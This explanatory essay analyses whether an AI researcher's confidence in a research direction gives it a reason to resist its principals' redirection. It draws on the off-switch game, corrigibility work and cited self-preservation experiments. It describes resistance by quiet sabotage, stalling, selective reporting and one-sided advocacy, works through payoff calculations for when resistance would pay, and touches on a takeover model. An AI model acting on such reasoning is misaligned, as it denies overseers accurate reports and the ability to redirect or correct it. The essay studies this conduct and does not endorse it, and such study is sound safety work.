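# Research conviction in AI systems and the incentive to resist redirection

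## What it means to redirect an AI researcher that has conviction

Automated alignment research uses AI systems to help make AI systems behave as the people responsible for them intend. An AI doing this or any other research pursues research directions, such as one method or hypothesis explored over many experiments. It may become firmly confident that one direction is right. That confidence is its conviction, and a large part of what people need to settle is whether conviction is a belief, a wish or a commitment. The AI's principals, the people or organisation entitled to direct its work, may disagree and redirect it to something else. The worry is that its conviction then gives it a reason to resist.

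### How far automated alignment research has come

Owen Cotton-Barratt's *Three types of automated alignment work* (2026) divides the field into three kinds of work. Empirical research means designing and running experiments, for instance on which training methods improve a model's score on an alignment test. Conceptual research means working out what alignment should mean and how to measure it. Direct work means making a particular system more aligned, for instance by auditing its training data. Cotton-Barratt thinks empirical research suits current AI best, since it takes nearly the same skills as research on making AI more capable. Conceptual research is harder to automate because it offers few checkable signs of progress. AI agents already do some empirical research. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, agents built by Chen, Wen and Kirchner found training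 methods that reduce faults, such as deception, that public benchmarks can measure.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives a reason to use AI for alignment research in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* He describes two feedback loops: AI systems speed up the development of more capable AI, and they could also speed up the work of keeping AI safe. If the safety work has to wait for humans, who are slow and scarce, it falls behind. He therefore sets an intermediate target, an "alignment MVP" (minimum viable product, a phrase he takes from the researcher Jan Leike), which is AI labour that safely does every cognitive task in alignment research at least as well as top human experts. He argues that building one is no harder than building an aligned superintelligence, because if humans could build the superintelligence unaided, they could also build the MVP, and would then have its help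 with the rest. Building the MVP first may also turn out to be the only route that works.

Carlsmith distinguishes this target from "hand-off", the point where humans no longer play a meaningful part in keeping the research safe or good. Before hand-off, humans could let the AI's research run and step in only where they see a problem. Stepping in will often mean telling the AI to work on something else, so this arrangement depends on AI researchers that accept redirection.

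Redirection also depends on humans seeing the problem. Carlsmith is fairly hopeful about research that people can check by experiment or formal proof, and less so about conceptual research, where they mostly have to think it through and hope to agree. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) is more pessimistic. Nobody can directly measure the alignment of a sufficiently advanced AI, so researchers measure proxies and judge how much those show, and mistakes in AI-made research are likely to be harder to spot than mistakes in human research. Agents with the same weights and training data also tend to produce correlated work. If a hundred copies of one model share a conviction about which direction to pursue, their principals have something much closer to one opinion than to a hundred.

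The best-known figure for how much research AI systems lead covers AI research and development as a whole. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimated that the company's model Claude led about 26% of this work at Anthropic in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. Leading a task means doing most of it from a high-level prompt while humans supervise. Claude did none of the measured work with full autonomy, but it was at least a collaborator in more than 90%. Anthropic built the index from about 15,000 tasks in its internal records and used Claude models to do the rating. An outside evaluation, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), found that AI was speeding up the company's research mainly by assisting people, and could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own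 to the most important parts of model training. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so readers have to take much of this on trust.

For now, humans mostly choose the directions. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that people at the company still set research priorities and judge which ideas to pursue, and that high-level planning makes up a minimal fraction of what its coding agents write. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026), a study of how people direct research agents, likewise found human involvement pivotal, most of all in coming up with ideas. People also already routinely change an AI's course while it works. At OpenAI, they intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

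But the AI's own judgement about what to do next is improving. Anthropic tested whether Claude could pick a better next step than a human researcher at difficult points in real research sessions. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Claude scored 51% in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. It is now plausible that an AI could be right when it disagrees with its principals.

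### Why a researcher is thought to need conviction

Promising directions often look bad for a long time before they work. Suppose a method yields no gain until five parts are in place, and each experiment adds one part. The first four experiments will fail whether the method is sound or hopeless, so those failures are little evidence against it, and a researcher who quits after the second never finds out whether it works. But a researcher whose method is hopeless can use the same reasoning to justify continuing.

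*Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (Du and Chung, 2026) describes Station, an environment whose rules make AI researchers persist with a direction. Six agents choose their own directions, run experiments and publish papers for one another over 300 rounds. Each agent pledges to stay with its direction for at least 60 rounds, and an AI Supervisor turns down almost every request to leave early, telling the agent to debug or investigate further. Every 50 rounds, the agents also review their work from the standpoint of an outside human expert. On one task, the agents had to rediscover a published paper's findings on how a game-playing network plans its moves, without access to the paper. They recovered 75.8% of the findings with these mechanisms in place. Without them, they recovered 57.9%, and the average project shortened from 67.0 rounds to 55.5. Recovery fell most for findings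 that required agents to build on their own earlier results.

This is one task with three runs in each condition, and Du and Chung removed the two mechanisms together, so we can't tell how much the pledge contributed. The result is still decent evidence that persistence improves results, but weaker evidence that conviction does, because a rule kept the agents on course whether or not they had any conviction. The review prompts also encourage both persistence and changing course. One question is whether the agent has a plan reaching at least 60 rounds ahead or simply reacts to each result. Another is whether the agent has locked itself into a single method and is only pretending to do research.

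AI researchers have both stopped investigating too early and stayed too close to ideas that had already worked. The agent in *Search Discipline for Long-Horizon Research Agents* (2026) tended to settle on the first defensible explanation and write its report after one shallow pass, unless something outside it forced more work. In *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026), an agent kept proposing ideas close to its latest success and ignored several directions listed in its brief. It explored some of them only after a human told it to.

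Principals will often have good reason to give such an instruction. One author of the planning paper rated 24 proposals by Station's agents that went beyond the paper's findings, and gave three quarters of them 1 or 2 points out of 5. The author thought too many focused on details that would reveal little about the main question.

### Reassigning, stopping, replacing, retraining

Principals have several ways to move an AI off the research direction it thinks best. They can reassign it, so that the same system, with the same goals, works on the alternative direction. They can stop it by ending the run or shutting the system down. They can replace it by giving the project to another system or a person. Or they can retrain it so that it wants something else.

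Stopping an agent is different from redirecting its research, though the two are easily confused. In Station, an agent leaves after at most 150 rounds, but its line of research can continue because a successor running on the same model can inherit it, along with the agent's name and private notes. Reassignment keeps the agent running but takes a worker away from its favoured direction. An AI that cared only about its own continued operation would have no reason to resist reassignment, while an AI that cared only about its direction might accept being replaced by a successor that continued the work.

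Redirection here means only reassignment, an instruction to leave one research direction for another. Resistance is anything the AI does to stop that instruction from taking effect. An AI can call the switch a mistake and give its reasons without resisting, as long as it then switches. It resists if it officially switches but keeps using its computing time for the old experiments, or if it deliberately does poor work on the new direction in the hope that its principals will send it back.

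### Beliefs, wants and the argument itself

A credence is a degree of belief, expressed as a probability. A weather forecaster who thinks there is a 70% chance of rain tomorrow has a credence of 0.7 that it will rain. Credences are calibrated when they match frequencies, for example when it rains on about 70% of the days to which the forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain. A farmer with a crop in the ground may have the same credence as the forecaster, but he also wants it to rain. His preference for one outcome over another is a stake, and the forecaster can have her credence without one.

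A terminal goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, as the farmer wants his children to be healthy. An instrumental reason is a reason to do something because it helps the agent get what it wants. The farmer has an instrumental reason to irrigate in a dry year, because the harvest pays for his children's food. In this sense, an AI wants something if it tends to choose actions by how well they bring that thing about, whether or not it feels anything.

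Corrigibility, the subject of a 2015 paper by Nate Soares and colleagues, means accepting correction, redirection and shutdown by one's principals without working against them. If a corrigible AI is told to stop halfway through a long experiment and thinks the order is wrong, it says so but still stops.

An AI researcher is convinced that one research direction is the right one, and it wants that direction to succeed. Moving the AI to another direction makes the one it favours less likely to succeed, so the AI has an instrumental reason to resist the move.

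An AI that has a reason to resist redirection won't necessarily resist, since it may have stronger reasons to comply. The opening sentence also combines a conviction with a desire, which usually occur together in a human scientist.

### A running example

Suppose an AI is looking for a reliable way to tell when a language model is lying. The AI favours reading the model's activations, the numbers the network computes internally as it processes text, over questioning the model from many angles and looking for contradictions. It gives the first approach a 0.6 chance of solving the problem and the second a 0.4 chance. Its principals tell it to switch to the second.

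Each number is the AI's credence that working on that direction will produce a solution. The two numbers happen to add up to 1, but they don't have to, because both directions might work, or neither. If the AI is calibrated, directions it rates at 0.6 fail four times in ten, so it is far from certain of success. Still, by its own estimate, switching lowers the chance of a solution by 0.2, a third of the original chance.

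The principals may have read the same results and arrived at 0.3 and 0.5, or they may accept the AI's numbers and want the switch anyway, because another team already works on activations or because they need the computing power elsewhere. Whatever their reason, the AI keeps running, nobody alters its goals, and a later instruction could send it back to its old work.

If the AI resisted by doing poor work on the alternative, the principals would have trouble noticing. The AI estimates that the alternative would fail 60% of the time even with honest effort. If sabotage makes failure certain, a failure multiplies the odds of sabotage by 1/0.6, or about 1.7, so principals who thought sabotage very unlikely beforehand would still think so afterwards.

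The numbers describe what the AI believes but not what it wants. It could want a solution from any source, want activation-reading in particular to succeed, or want something unrelated to the problem.

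## How caring about a direction becomes a reason to resist leaving it

Whether an AI has a reason to resist redirection depends on what it wants. Written out, the argument that it does has four premises:

1. The AI prefers worlds in which its favoured direction succeeds.
2. Redirection lowers the chance that it succeeds.
3. Some act available to the AI would prevent or weaken the redirection.
4. The AI chooses acts by their expected results.

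If all four are true, the AI has an instrumental reason to perform that act. Whether it does so depends on the act's downsides.

### How each premise could be false

The first premise is false of an AI that doesn't mind which direction succeeds, but an AI could come to prefer one without anyone intending it. The Astral Codex Ten blog post *Why Worry About Incorrigible Claude?* argues that rewarding an AI for completing tasks will leave it with a scattered set of goals that only roughly track completing tasks, much as evolution left people wanting sex and status as well as children. An AI repeatedly rewarded for getting its method to work might therefore come to want its methods to work. Developers also have a motive to encourage something close to this, because long projects need persistence, though *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) describes a tension between persistence and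 accepting correction. All this is a guess about what training instils, and an agent can persist without caring which direction succeeds, as Station's rule-bound agents may have done.

The AI also has to care about results far enough in the future. In *When should we worry about AI power-seeking?*, Carlsmith lists a long enough time horizon among the conditions for an AI to seek power, and the same condition applies to resisting a change of research direction. An AI that cares only about today's results has little reason to protect a method that may take months to work.

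The second premise can be false even if the AI cares a great deal about the direction. Another team may continue it, or the principals may plan to return to it later with better tools. The AI may also expect its principals to catch its mistakes when they overrule it. In *The Veto Variable*, Clark (2026) argues formally that an agent pursuing almost any goal would prefer humans to override it less often, but the argument covers only agents that see no corrective value in being overridden.

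Principals can undermine the third premise by taking away the AI's means of resisting. If no act would leave the AI better off than complying, it has, in Clark's words, "a regret, not a plan". But blocking one act may make another the AI's best option. *Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2026) describes a grid world in which an AI has to cross a tile that may trigger a request to shut down. Left alone, the AI does best by walking straight to its target and refusing any request. If its designers forbid refusal, it does best by detouring to press a button that prevents requests. If they reward it for accepting requests, it does best by triggering them on purpose.

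This premise is especially hard to remove when the order is to change research direction. Principals can cut the power to a machine without its help, but a redirected researcher has to carry out the change itself, and it can do that slowly or badly. It would first have to think of resisting this way. Carlsmith points out that an AI might never consider going rogue when it plans, but a capable researcher would probably notice that it could work slowly.

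The fourth premise is false for an AI that follows the rule "switch when told to", at least when it chooses whether to switch. It could predict that switching will ruin the project and switch anyway. Hudson's proposal also changes how the AI chooses. The AI scores each act by how well the act would serve the original goal if the AI refused all changes, then adds a small bonus for accepting them. Clark notes that his argument doesn't cover agents with incomplete preferences, which for some pairs of outcomes neither prefer one nor rate the two as equal.

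### The gain from resisting

A simple formula gives the size of the AI's reason:

gain from resisting = (chance that resistance works × value lost by complying) − cost of resisting

If the AI complies, it loses the value it expects from staying on its favoured direction, minus the value it expects from switching. The gain from resisting is measured relative to complying, so if that gain is positive, the AI expects to do better by resisting. If it tries to resist and fails, it ends up where complying would have left it, minus whatever it lost in the attempt.

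Suppose resistance works half the time and lowers the AI's payoff by 0.05, on a scale where getting what the AI wants is worth 1. The credences are still 0.6 for reading activations and 0.4 for questioning the model from many angles. Assume for now that nobody else will work on activations if the AI leaves.

What the AI gains depends on which of four kinds it is. A partisan wants activation-reading in particular to succeed. A solver wants a reliable lie detector and doesn't care which method produces it. An instruction-follower wants its principals' current instructions carried out. A disinterested AI assigns the same probabilities as the others but has no stake in the outcome.

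| Kind of AI | Value lost by complying | Gain from resisting | Gain if the alternative's chance rises to 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partisan | 0.6 | 0.5 × 0.6 − 0.05 = 0.25 | 0.5 × 0.6 − 0.05 = 0.25 |
| Solver | 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 | 0.5 × 0.2 − 0.05 = 0.05 | 0.5 × (0.6 − 0.7) − 0.05 = −0.10 |
| Instruction-follower | 0 − 1 = −1 | 0.5 × (−1) − 0.05 = −0.55 | −0.55 |
| Disinterested AI | 0 | 0.5 × 0 − 0.05 = −0.05 | −0.05 |

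The partisan loses the full 0.6 by complying, because success at questioning wouldn't make activation-reading succeed. The solver loses only the difference between the two methods' chances of success. If new results raise questioning's chance to 0.7, the solver would rather switch, but the partisan's gain from resisting stays the same because it doesn't depend on that chance. Principals can therefore persuade a solver not to resist by showing it that their method works. To persuade a partisan, they would have to show it that its own method doesn't work, and it would still gain from resisting until its credence in activation-reading had fallen from 0.6 to 0.1.

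The solver also stops resisting before it changes its mind. Once it gives the alternative a chance of 0.5, it gains nothing by resisting. Between 0.5 and 0.6, it still thinks its principals are making a mistake, but the mistake is too small to be worth resisting.

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) similarly distinguishes final goals, his name for terminal goals, from subgoals. He argues that an agent has a reason to protect its final goals from change but will routinely want to revise its subgoals as it learns more. Activation-reading is a final goal for the partisan but only a subgoal for the solver.

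A real AI could be a mixture of the two, dividing its concern between solving the problem and seeing activation-reading succeed. With the alternative at 0.7, it gains by resisting the switch if more than about 29% of that concern is for activation-reading. An AI that mostly wants the problem solved could therefore resist a switch it believes would help solve it.

The instruction-follower looks safest, since successful resistance would defeat its own goal. But if it thinks an earlier order to make activation-reading work is still in force, it will behave like a partisan of that approach. Something like this may already happen. *SurvAIval* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) placed 15 models in simulated jobs where a person hands an agent a decision about itself, such as whether to accept a shutdown or give up computing resources. One model, Qwen3.8-27B, repeatedly referred to its assigned goal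 and planned to hide its actions. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this may reflect how it interpreted its role rather than an attempt to protect itself.

An AI that doesn't care about its research direction has nothing to gain by resisting redirection. If it also doesn't mind the downsides of resisting, its wants give it no reason to comply or to resist. Something else, such as a trained habit of following instructions, has to make it switch directions.

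### Wanting success and wanting to be the one who succeeds

Now suppose the principals give activation-reading to another team when they move the AI, and the AI thinks that team is just as likely to succeed. The partisan no longer loses anything by complying, so its gain from resisting falls from 0.25 to −0.05. But if it gives the team a 0.5 chance of success and itself 0.6, it breaks even, and if it gives the team any less, it gains by resisting again. An AI that overestimates its own ability could therefore have a reason to resist even though it cares only about the method.

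An AI that wants authorship, meaning it wants to be the one who makes activation-reading work, loses 0.6 however good the other team is, and its gain stays at 0.25. This AI and the partisan had the same reason to resist when nobody else could take over the work, but their reasons differ once the work goes to a capable team.

The solver should welcome having the other team read activations while the AI questions the model, because this gives two chances of a solution. If the two methods succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one works is 1 − (0.4 × 0.6) = 0.76, against 0.6 if the AI stays where it is and nobody tries the alternative. Resisting would now lower the chance of a solution by 0.16.

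It is unclear who counts as "the one who succeeds" when the agent is an AI. Bostrom observes that software agents can make exact copies of themselves, so they needn't care much about preserving one particular implementation. An AI that wants to be the one who succeeds might be content if a copy finished the work, or it might see the copy as a rival. Clark makes a related exception by limiting his argument to goals that need the agent itself to keep operating, which excludes goals it could delegate.

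Zhang and colleagues have some evidence that concern for the task and concern for oneself can change independently in current models. They define "self-preservation" as any act that prevents, delays or reverses an agent's own shutdown, replacement, restriction or retraining. They found it in 26.4% of episodes. Agents cited their own fate in 37% of those episodes, the task in 30% and other people in 19%. When the researchers replaced permanent deletion with a restricted mode, cases in which agents cited their own fate fell from 10% to 3% of all episodes, while cases in which they cited the task stayed at 12%. When the researchers instead made the work less likely to fail without the agent, cases in which agents cited the task roughly halved, while cases in which they cited their own fate didn't change.

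This is roughly what one would expect if a good replacement reassures an AI that cares about the task but not one that cares about itself. It doesn't directly test authorship, since an agent can fear deletion without caring who gets a result, and the reasons an agent states may not be its real ones. But a comparison that doesn't rely on stated reasons supports the same explanation. Agents resisted a cost cut in 51% of episodes when it would remove the agent, and in 64% when it would remove an ordinary tool, where they can't have been protecting themselves.

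### Resistance that passes for ordinary work

An AI can resist redirection in subtle ways. It can report the activation experiments that worked and leave out the ones that failed. It can agree to switch methods and then spend two more weeks finishing a run with the old one. Or it can give its principals an accurate comparison of the two methods that mentions only the weaknesses of the one it doesn't favor.

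An AI can disagree openly with its principals without resisting them, as long as they can still make an informed decision after reading the comparison. It can argue hard for activation-reading if it includes its failed experiments, but leaving them out to change the principals' minds is resistance.

*Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) describes one-sided advocacy by a model trained on example responses (supervised fine-tuning, or SFT) to treat its own continued operation as worth preserving. The model played a university help-desk assistant while the university was moving its accounts to a new system. The user repeatedly asked for a short incident note, not a pitch, but the model still recommended keeping itself available throughout the move, citing the troubleshooting context it had built up and the risks of a transition. An AI judge gave this 8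 out of 10 for self-preservation and called it clear advocacy, "but not refusal or deception". A research AI could argue against leaving a project in much the same way, and it would often be right, since switching does waste accumulated knowledge. This kind of resistance is therefore hard to identify from any single message.

In 35% of the self-preservation episodes in Zhang and colleagues' simulations, the agent promised to take the step its principal needed and never took it. The agent blocked the outcome in 82% of self-preservation cases when it had to take the step itself, but in fewer than half when the step would happen unless it interfered. Redirection normally requires the AI to act, so it is vulnerable to this sort of stalling. Principals could reduce that risk by having the old project's computing budget run out on a fixed date, instead of asking the AI to wind the project down.

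Selective reporting is harder to deal with in that way. In 13% of the self-preservation cases, the agent made the expected tool call but altered what it submitted, for example by leaving important information out of a report. A log showing that the agent filed its report on time wouldn't reveal this.

Mild resistance may rarely work, but the AI risks so little by trying it that it can still come out ahead. Suppose a slanted report has a one in ten chance of keeping the AI on activation-reading and a downside of only 0.01. The partisan gains 0.1 × 0.6 − 0.01 = 0.05, and even the solver gains 0.01. Clark finds the same pattern among people and companies. Employees almost never try to overthrow their employers, but they do make themselves hard to replace and withhold useful information. If AI researchers resist redirection at all, they seem most likely to start with mild resistance of this kind.

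### When other considerations outweigh the reason

Carlsmith argues that whether an AI goes rogue depends on how all its options compare, so showing that it has some incentive to do so isn't enough. He gives the example of an employee who thinks she has a 50% chance of getting away with stealing $10 million from her company. She would like the money, but she may also like her job, dislike lying and stealing, dread getting caught, and not want to spend her life on the run. If these considerations outweigh the appeal of the money, she stays honest even though she still wants it.

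An AI's other preferences can work in the same way. In the original example, the partisan stops gaining once the total cost of resisting reaches 0.30. If it dislikes deceiving its principals enough to add 0.30 to the existing cost of 0.05, its gain from resisting falls from 0.25 to −0.05. A much smaller dislike, anything over 0.05, is enough to hold back the solver. A weak preference for a direction may also not be worth acting on. If the partisan cared about activation-reading only a tenth as much, with the cost unchanged, its gain would be −0.02.

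Resisting can also leave the AI worse off than complying. Clark's formula has the same form as the one above, but it separately subtracts the chance of provoking a harsher intervention times the extra loss that intervention would bring. Suppose that if the partisan complies, there is a one in three chance that its principals will later send it back to activation-reading. That prospect is worth 0.2 to it, so complying loses it only 0.4. Suppose also that the principals catch every failed attempt to resist and then never let the AI work on activation-reading again. The gain from resisting is 0.5 × 0.4 − 0.05 − 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.05, down from 0.25. If resistance works only 40% of the time, the gain is −0.01 and the partisan does better to comply. A partisan therefore has something to lose by resisting if its principals sometimes return to abandoned directions.

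Patience also matters, as Saklakov (2026) shows in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* for the much more extreme case of an AI deciding whether to seize control from humans. In his model, an AI earns a fixed reward at every step, and humans may shut it down at any step. A takeover always succeeds and removes that risk for good, but it carries a one-off penalty. With a 1% chance of shutdown per step, an AI that values each step's reward at 99% of the one before gains from a takeover with any penalty up to about 49 steps' reward. If it values each step at only 90% of the one before, a takeover isn't worthwhile even with no penalty, because it uses up a step and the safety it brings lies mostly in a future the AI barely counts. An impatient research AI would likewise have less reason to fight for a method whose benefits come late, though it might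 also be worse at long projects.

A reason to resist may be outweighed now but prevail later if circumstances change. Carlsmith notes that the risk of failure no longer deters an AI powerful enough to be sure of success, and that with many routes to choose from, it can probably find one its scruples allow. The partisan's dislike of deception brought its gain from resisting down to −0.05. If it became capable enough for resistance to work 90% of the time, its gain would be 0.9 × 0.6 − 0.35 = 0.19, and it would resist. A solver with the same dislike of deception would still lose 0.17 by resisting, because success would gain it at most 0.2.

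## When a confident belief is enough to produce resistance

The solver, whose goal is a lie detector by any method, had a small gain from resisting, but that calculation assumed the order wouldn't change the solver's credences. The principals may have information the solver lacks, so their order is evidence about which method is better. That evidence might narrow the gap between the two credences enough to remove the gain. If it doesn't, the solver still has a reason to resist, even though it has no attachment to its research direction.

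Formal work on how much an AI's confidence should fall when its principals overrule it mostly concerns shutdown. However, Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017) point out in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* that the off-switch model also covers any other decision an agent could leave to a human.

### The off-switch game

The model comes from Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*. A robot wants whatever is best for a human, but it isn't sure how good a certain action would be for her. The action's value to her is U, which may be positive or negative. The game has three steps:

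1. The robot acts at once, switches itself off, or proposes the action and waits.
2. If the robot waits, the human either lets it go ahead or switches it off.
3. If the action goes ahead, both of them receive U. If the robot is off, both receive 0.

In this game, a rational human allows the action unless U is negative. If the robot waits for her decision, it gets U when U is positive and 0 when U is negative. If it acts at once, it gets U even when the action does harm. Waiting is therefore never worse than acting or switching off, and it is strictly better than both if the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative. This is the paper's main theorem, and it holds even for a robot that is highly confident its action is good.

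In a numerical example from *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025), Rob, an AI assistant, is considering booking an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob believes the booking's value to her is equally likely to be anything from −10 to 90, so booking without asking has an expected value of 40. If Rob asks first, there is a 90% chance that Alice says yes, and the bookings she approves are worth 45 on average, so asking has an expected value of 0.9 × 45 = 40.5. Asking is better by 0.5 because it avoids a 10% chance of a booking worth −5 to her on average.

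Rob gains more from asking when he is less confident. If the value is equally likely to be anything from −40 to 60, booking without asking is worth 10 on average and asking is worth 18.

The theorem can cover both Rob, who is unsure about Alice's tastes, and the solver, which is certain of its goal but unsure how to reach it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that a robot could know a human's preferences perfectly and still need an off switch, because the human might know a fact about the world that the robot doesn't. Clark likewise separates an agent's certainty about its goal from its certainty about its own competence, and doubt about either can give the agent a reason to value being overruled.

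But the theorem also requires the human to know whether the action is good, as Alice knows whether she would like the hotel. Nobody can judge with the same authority whether activation-reading will work.

### What a small chance of human error does

Now suppose Alice's answer is wrong with probability e, whichever answer is right. For example, a bad connection might turn yes into no. Neth also considers that Alice might lie or deceive herself about what she wants.

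If Alice would like the hotel, Rob now hears yes only a fraction 1 − e of the time, so the 40.5 shrinks to 40.5 × (1 − e). If she wouldn't like it, Rob sometimes hears yes anyway and makes a bad booking, which takes off another 0.1 × 5 × e = 0.5e. Altogether:

value of asking = 40.5 − 41e

Once e exceeds 0.5/41, or about 1.2%, asking is worth less than the 40 Rob gets by booking without asking. Neth derives the same threshold by using Bayes' theorem to calculate how likely Alice is to want the hotel given what Rob hears.

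Rob can also use Bayes' theorem to decide what to do after Alice says no. With an error rate of 2%, a no lowers Rob's credence that she wants the hotel from 90% to about 16%. But a good booking is worth 45 on average and a bad one loses only 5, so booking against her answer still has an expected value of about 2.8. Rob would therefore book the hotel despite the large drop in its credence.

Neth uses this case to distinguish learning from deferring. Learning Alice's answer and then choosing freely is worth 40 to Rob, the same as not asking. Deferring to her answer is worth slightly less, because Rob can no longer ignore it. An AI researcher whose principals have just redirected it has already learned what they think, so it only has to decide whether to defer.

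Neth accepts that Rob is, in a sense, rational to ignore Alice. If Rob's prior (its probabilities before hearing from Alice) is reasonable, so is its decision. But the game was appealing because designers wouldn't have to specify human preferences correctly, since the robot would always ask. If humans sometimes give wrong answers, designers have to get the prior right instead, which is presumably just as hard. A lower error rate doesn't remove the problem, because for any rate above zero, a confident enough Rob will not defer.

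Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had already allowed for human error. They give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch. If the robot's beliefs about U follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², then:

gain from waiting = σ² × (how strongly the human's choice responds to U) − |μ| × (chance that the human overrules the robot)

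The second term is what the robot would lose if the off switch triggered at random. The first is what it gains because the human's choice depends on U. A confident robot has a small σ², so it gains little from the human's judgement. Designers can't simply make the robot more doubtful, because a robot with more doubt than its evidence warrants is less useful, and the loss is greater when it has more actions to choose from.

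### What obedience costs, and when it pays

In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) study a robot that receives a series of orders and learns from them what the human wants. They prove that the best possible robot obeys every order only if the human always gives the right one. If the human makes mistakes, the robot obeys less as it learns, until it follows only the right orders. A robot made to obey every order therefore carries out mistaken orders that it could have corrected.

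That result assumes the robot has an accurate model of the human. Milli and colleagues also simulated robots with the wrong list of things the human might care about. Robots whose lists included irrelevant items obeyed more than they needed to, but still did better than blindly obedient robots. Robots whose lists left items out obeyed too little, and sometimes did worse than blindly obedient ones.

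An AI system doing research could easily miss some of what its principals care about. Suppose it thinks they care only about getting a lie detector, when they also care about computing costs. It will see each sensible order to save computing power as a scientific mistake, and it will come to think less of their judgement.

Milli and colleagues recommend erring on the side of obedience for now. They also propose that the robot obey its first several orders while testing whether each one fits its model. If orders often don't fit, the model is probably missing something and the robot should keep obeying. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes cases where a robot has no incentive to follow shutdown commands because of programming errors in what it takes to be valuable. Carey would prefer obedience to depend on a smaller part of the system, such as one small module that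 designers have verified.

### When an AI has reason not to ask

Neth's other objection is that an AI may not value learning what humans think. The usual argument that it would value this relies on a 1967 theorem by I. J. Good. The theorem shows that free information never makes a decision worse in expectation if the agent maximises expected utility and is certain it will update its beliefs correctly.

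Both conditions can fail. Some theories of rational choice give extra weight to the worst outcomes, and an agent following one of them may refuse evidence because it might be misleading. Designers might want such an agent, since many people are cautious in the same way. Exact updating also takes so much computation that real systems can at best approximate it, and an advanced AI would probably know this about itself. If it assigns any probability to updating wrongly, then in some situations it does better to turn down free information.

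This objection matters less once the principals have given an order, because the AI can no longer avoid learning what they think. It matters more before then, because an AI that expects a persuasive but mistaken reviewer to talk it out of a good method has a reason to put off the review.

### Comparing the AI's confidence with the human's reliability

A simple rule illustrates when an AI with no attachment to its direction will still want to stay on it. Let p be the AI's credence that its own direction is better than the alternative, and let q be the probability that its principals correctly judge which is better. Assume for now that:

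- choosing wrongly costs the same whichever direction is better;
- the principals are equally reliable whether the AI is right or wrong;
- resistance costs nothing and always works.

The AI thinks its direction is better, and its principals tell it to leave. Either the AI is right and they are wrong, which has probability p(1 − q), or they are right and the AI is wrong, which has probability (1 − p)q. The AI's new credence in its direction is therefore

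p(1 − q) / [p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q]

This is above one half exactly when p(1 − q) > (1 − p)q, which simplifies to p > q. So the AI still prefers its own direction if its initial confidence in that direction, p, was higher than its principals' reliability, q.

Here p is different from the 0.6 in the running example, which is the chance that activation-reading produces a solution. An AI could be 90% sure that one direction is better than another and still expect both to fail.

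Suppose a calibrated AI faces 100 such choices, and in each it has a credence of 0.9 that its own direction is better. It is right in 90 of them. The table shows how often its principals would redirect it.

| Principals' reliability (q) | Redirections when the AI was right | Redirections when the AI was wrong | AI's credence after a redirection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 18 | 8 | 0.69 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 9 | 0.50 |
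| 0.95 | 4.5 | 9.5 | 0.32 |

With q at 0.8, the order lowers the AI's credence from 0.9 to 0.69, but the AI still thinks switching is a mistake. The better direction would win in 80 of the 100 cases if the AI always complied, and in 90 if it always resisted. So an AI can be calibrated, care only about solving the problem, give its principals' opinion the weight it deserves, and still have a reason to resist. With q at 0.95, the AI's credence falls to 0.32 and it would rather switch.

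Wängberg and colleagues' formula for the off-switch game gives the same result. If a good action is worth 1 and a bad one −1, acting is worth 2p − 1 and deferring is worth p + q − 1, so acting is better exactly when p > q. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) object that this model treats an irrational human as someone trying to minimise her own utility, and that its robot never learns what she prefers. In their version, the robot estimates her preferences from her past choices, some of them mistaken. They still find that the robot leaves its off switch alone only if it is uncertain about what she wants.

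The rule changes when the assumptions do. If wrongly leaving the AI's direction costs G and wrongly staying on it costs L, the AI prefers to stay when

p/(1 − p) × G/L > q/(1 − q)

For Rob, p is 0.9, G is 45 and L is 5, so the left side is 9 × 9 = 81. Rob would defer only if Alice were right 81 times out of 82, which is the same 1.2% error rate as before. An AI will require similarly extreme reliability from its principals if it thinks that abandoning its method could forfeit a breakthrough, while continuing would waste only some computing time.

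Shared mistakes do not change the threshold, which is still p > q, but they do affect the AI's credence. Suppose the AI and its principals have learned from the same misleading papers, so that with p at 0.9 and q at 0.8 they are both wrong in 5 cases out of 100, instead of the 2 expected if their errors were independent. That removes 3 cases from each kind of disagreement, leaving 15 where the AI is right and 5 where its principals are. The AI's credence that it is right after a redirection therefore rises from 0.69 to 0.75.

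The assumption that resistance itself doesn't reduce the AI's payoff matters most in practice. In the earlier example, resistance worked half the time and reduced the payoff by 0.05. With a credence of 0.69 after the order, the AI would gain by resisting only if the better direction's chance of producing a solution were at least 0.26 higher than the other's. Many research disagreements will involve smaller differences, and in those cases p > q won't be enough to make resistance worthwhile.

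### The problem of fully updated deference

So far p has been fixed, but an AI keeps learning. Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* explains why continued learning could undermine any plan to make an AI defer by leaving it uncertain about its goal.

Suppose an AI thinks that one of three goals is right and that humans know which. It begins to pursue the first, and then sees its programmers walking towards the off switch. It concludes that the first goal is wrong and gives the other two a 50% chance each. It could pursue a compromise between them, or it could shut down and let the humans pursue the right one. If the compromise would achieve 50% of what is possible on either goal, and the humans, though less capable than the AI, would achieve 70% on the right one, the AI should let them switch it off.

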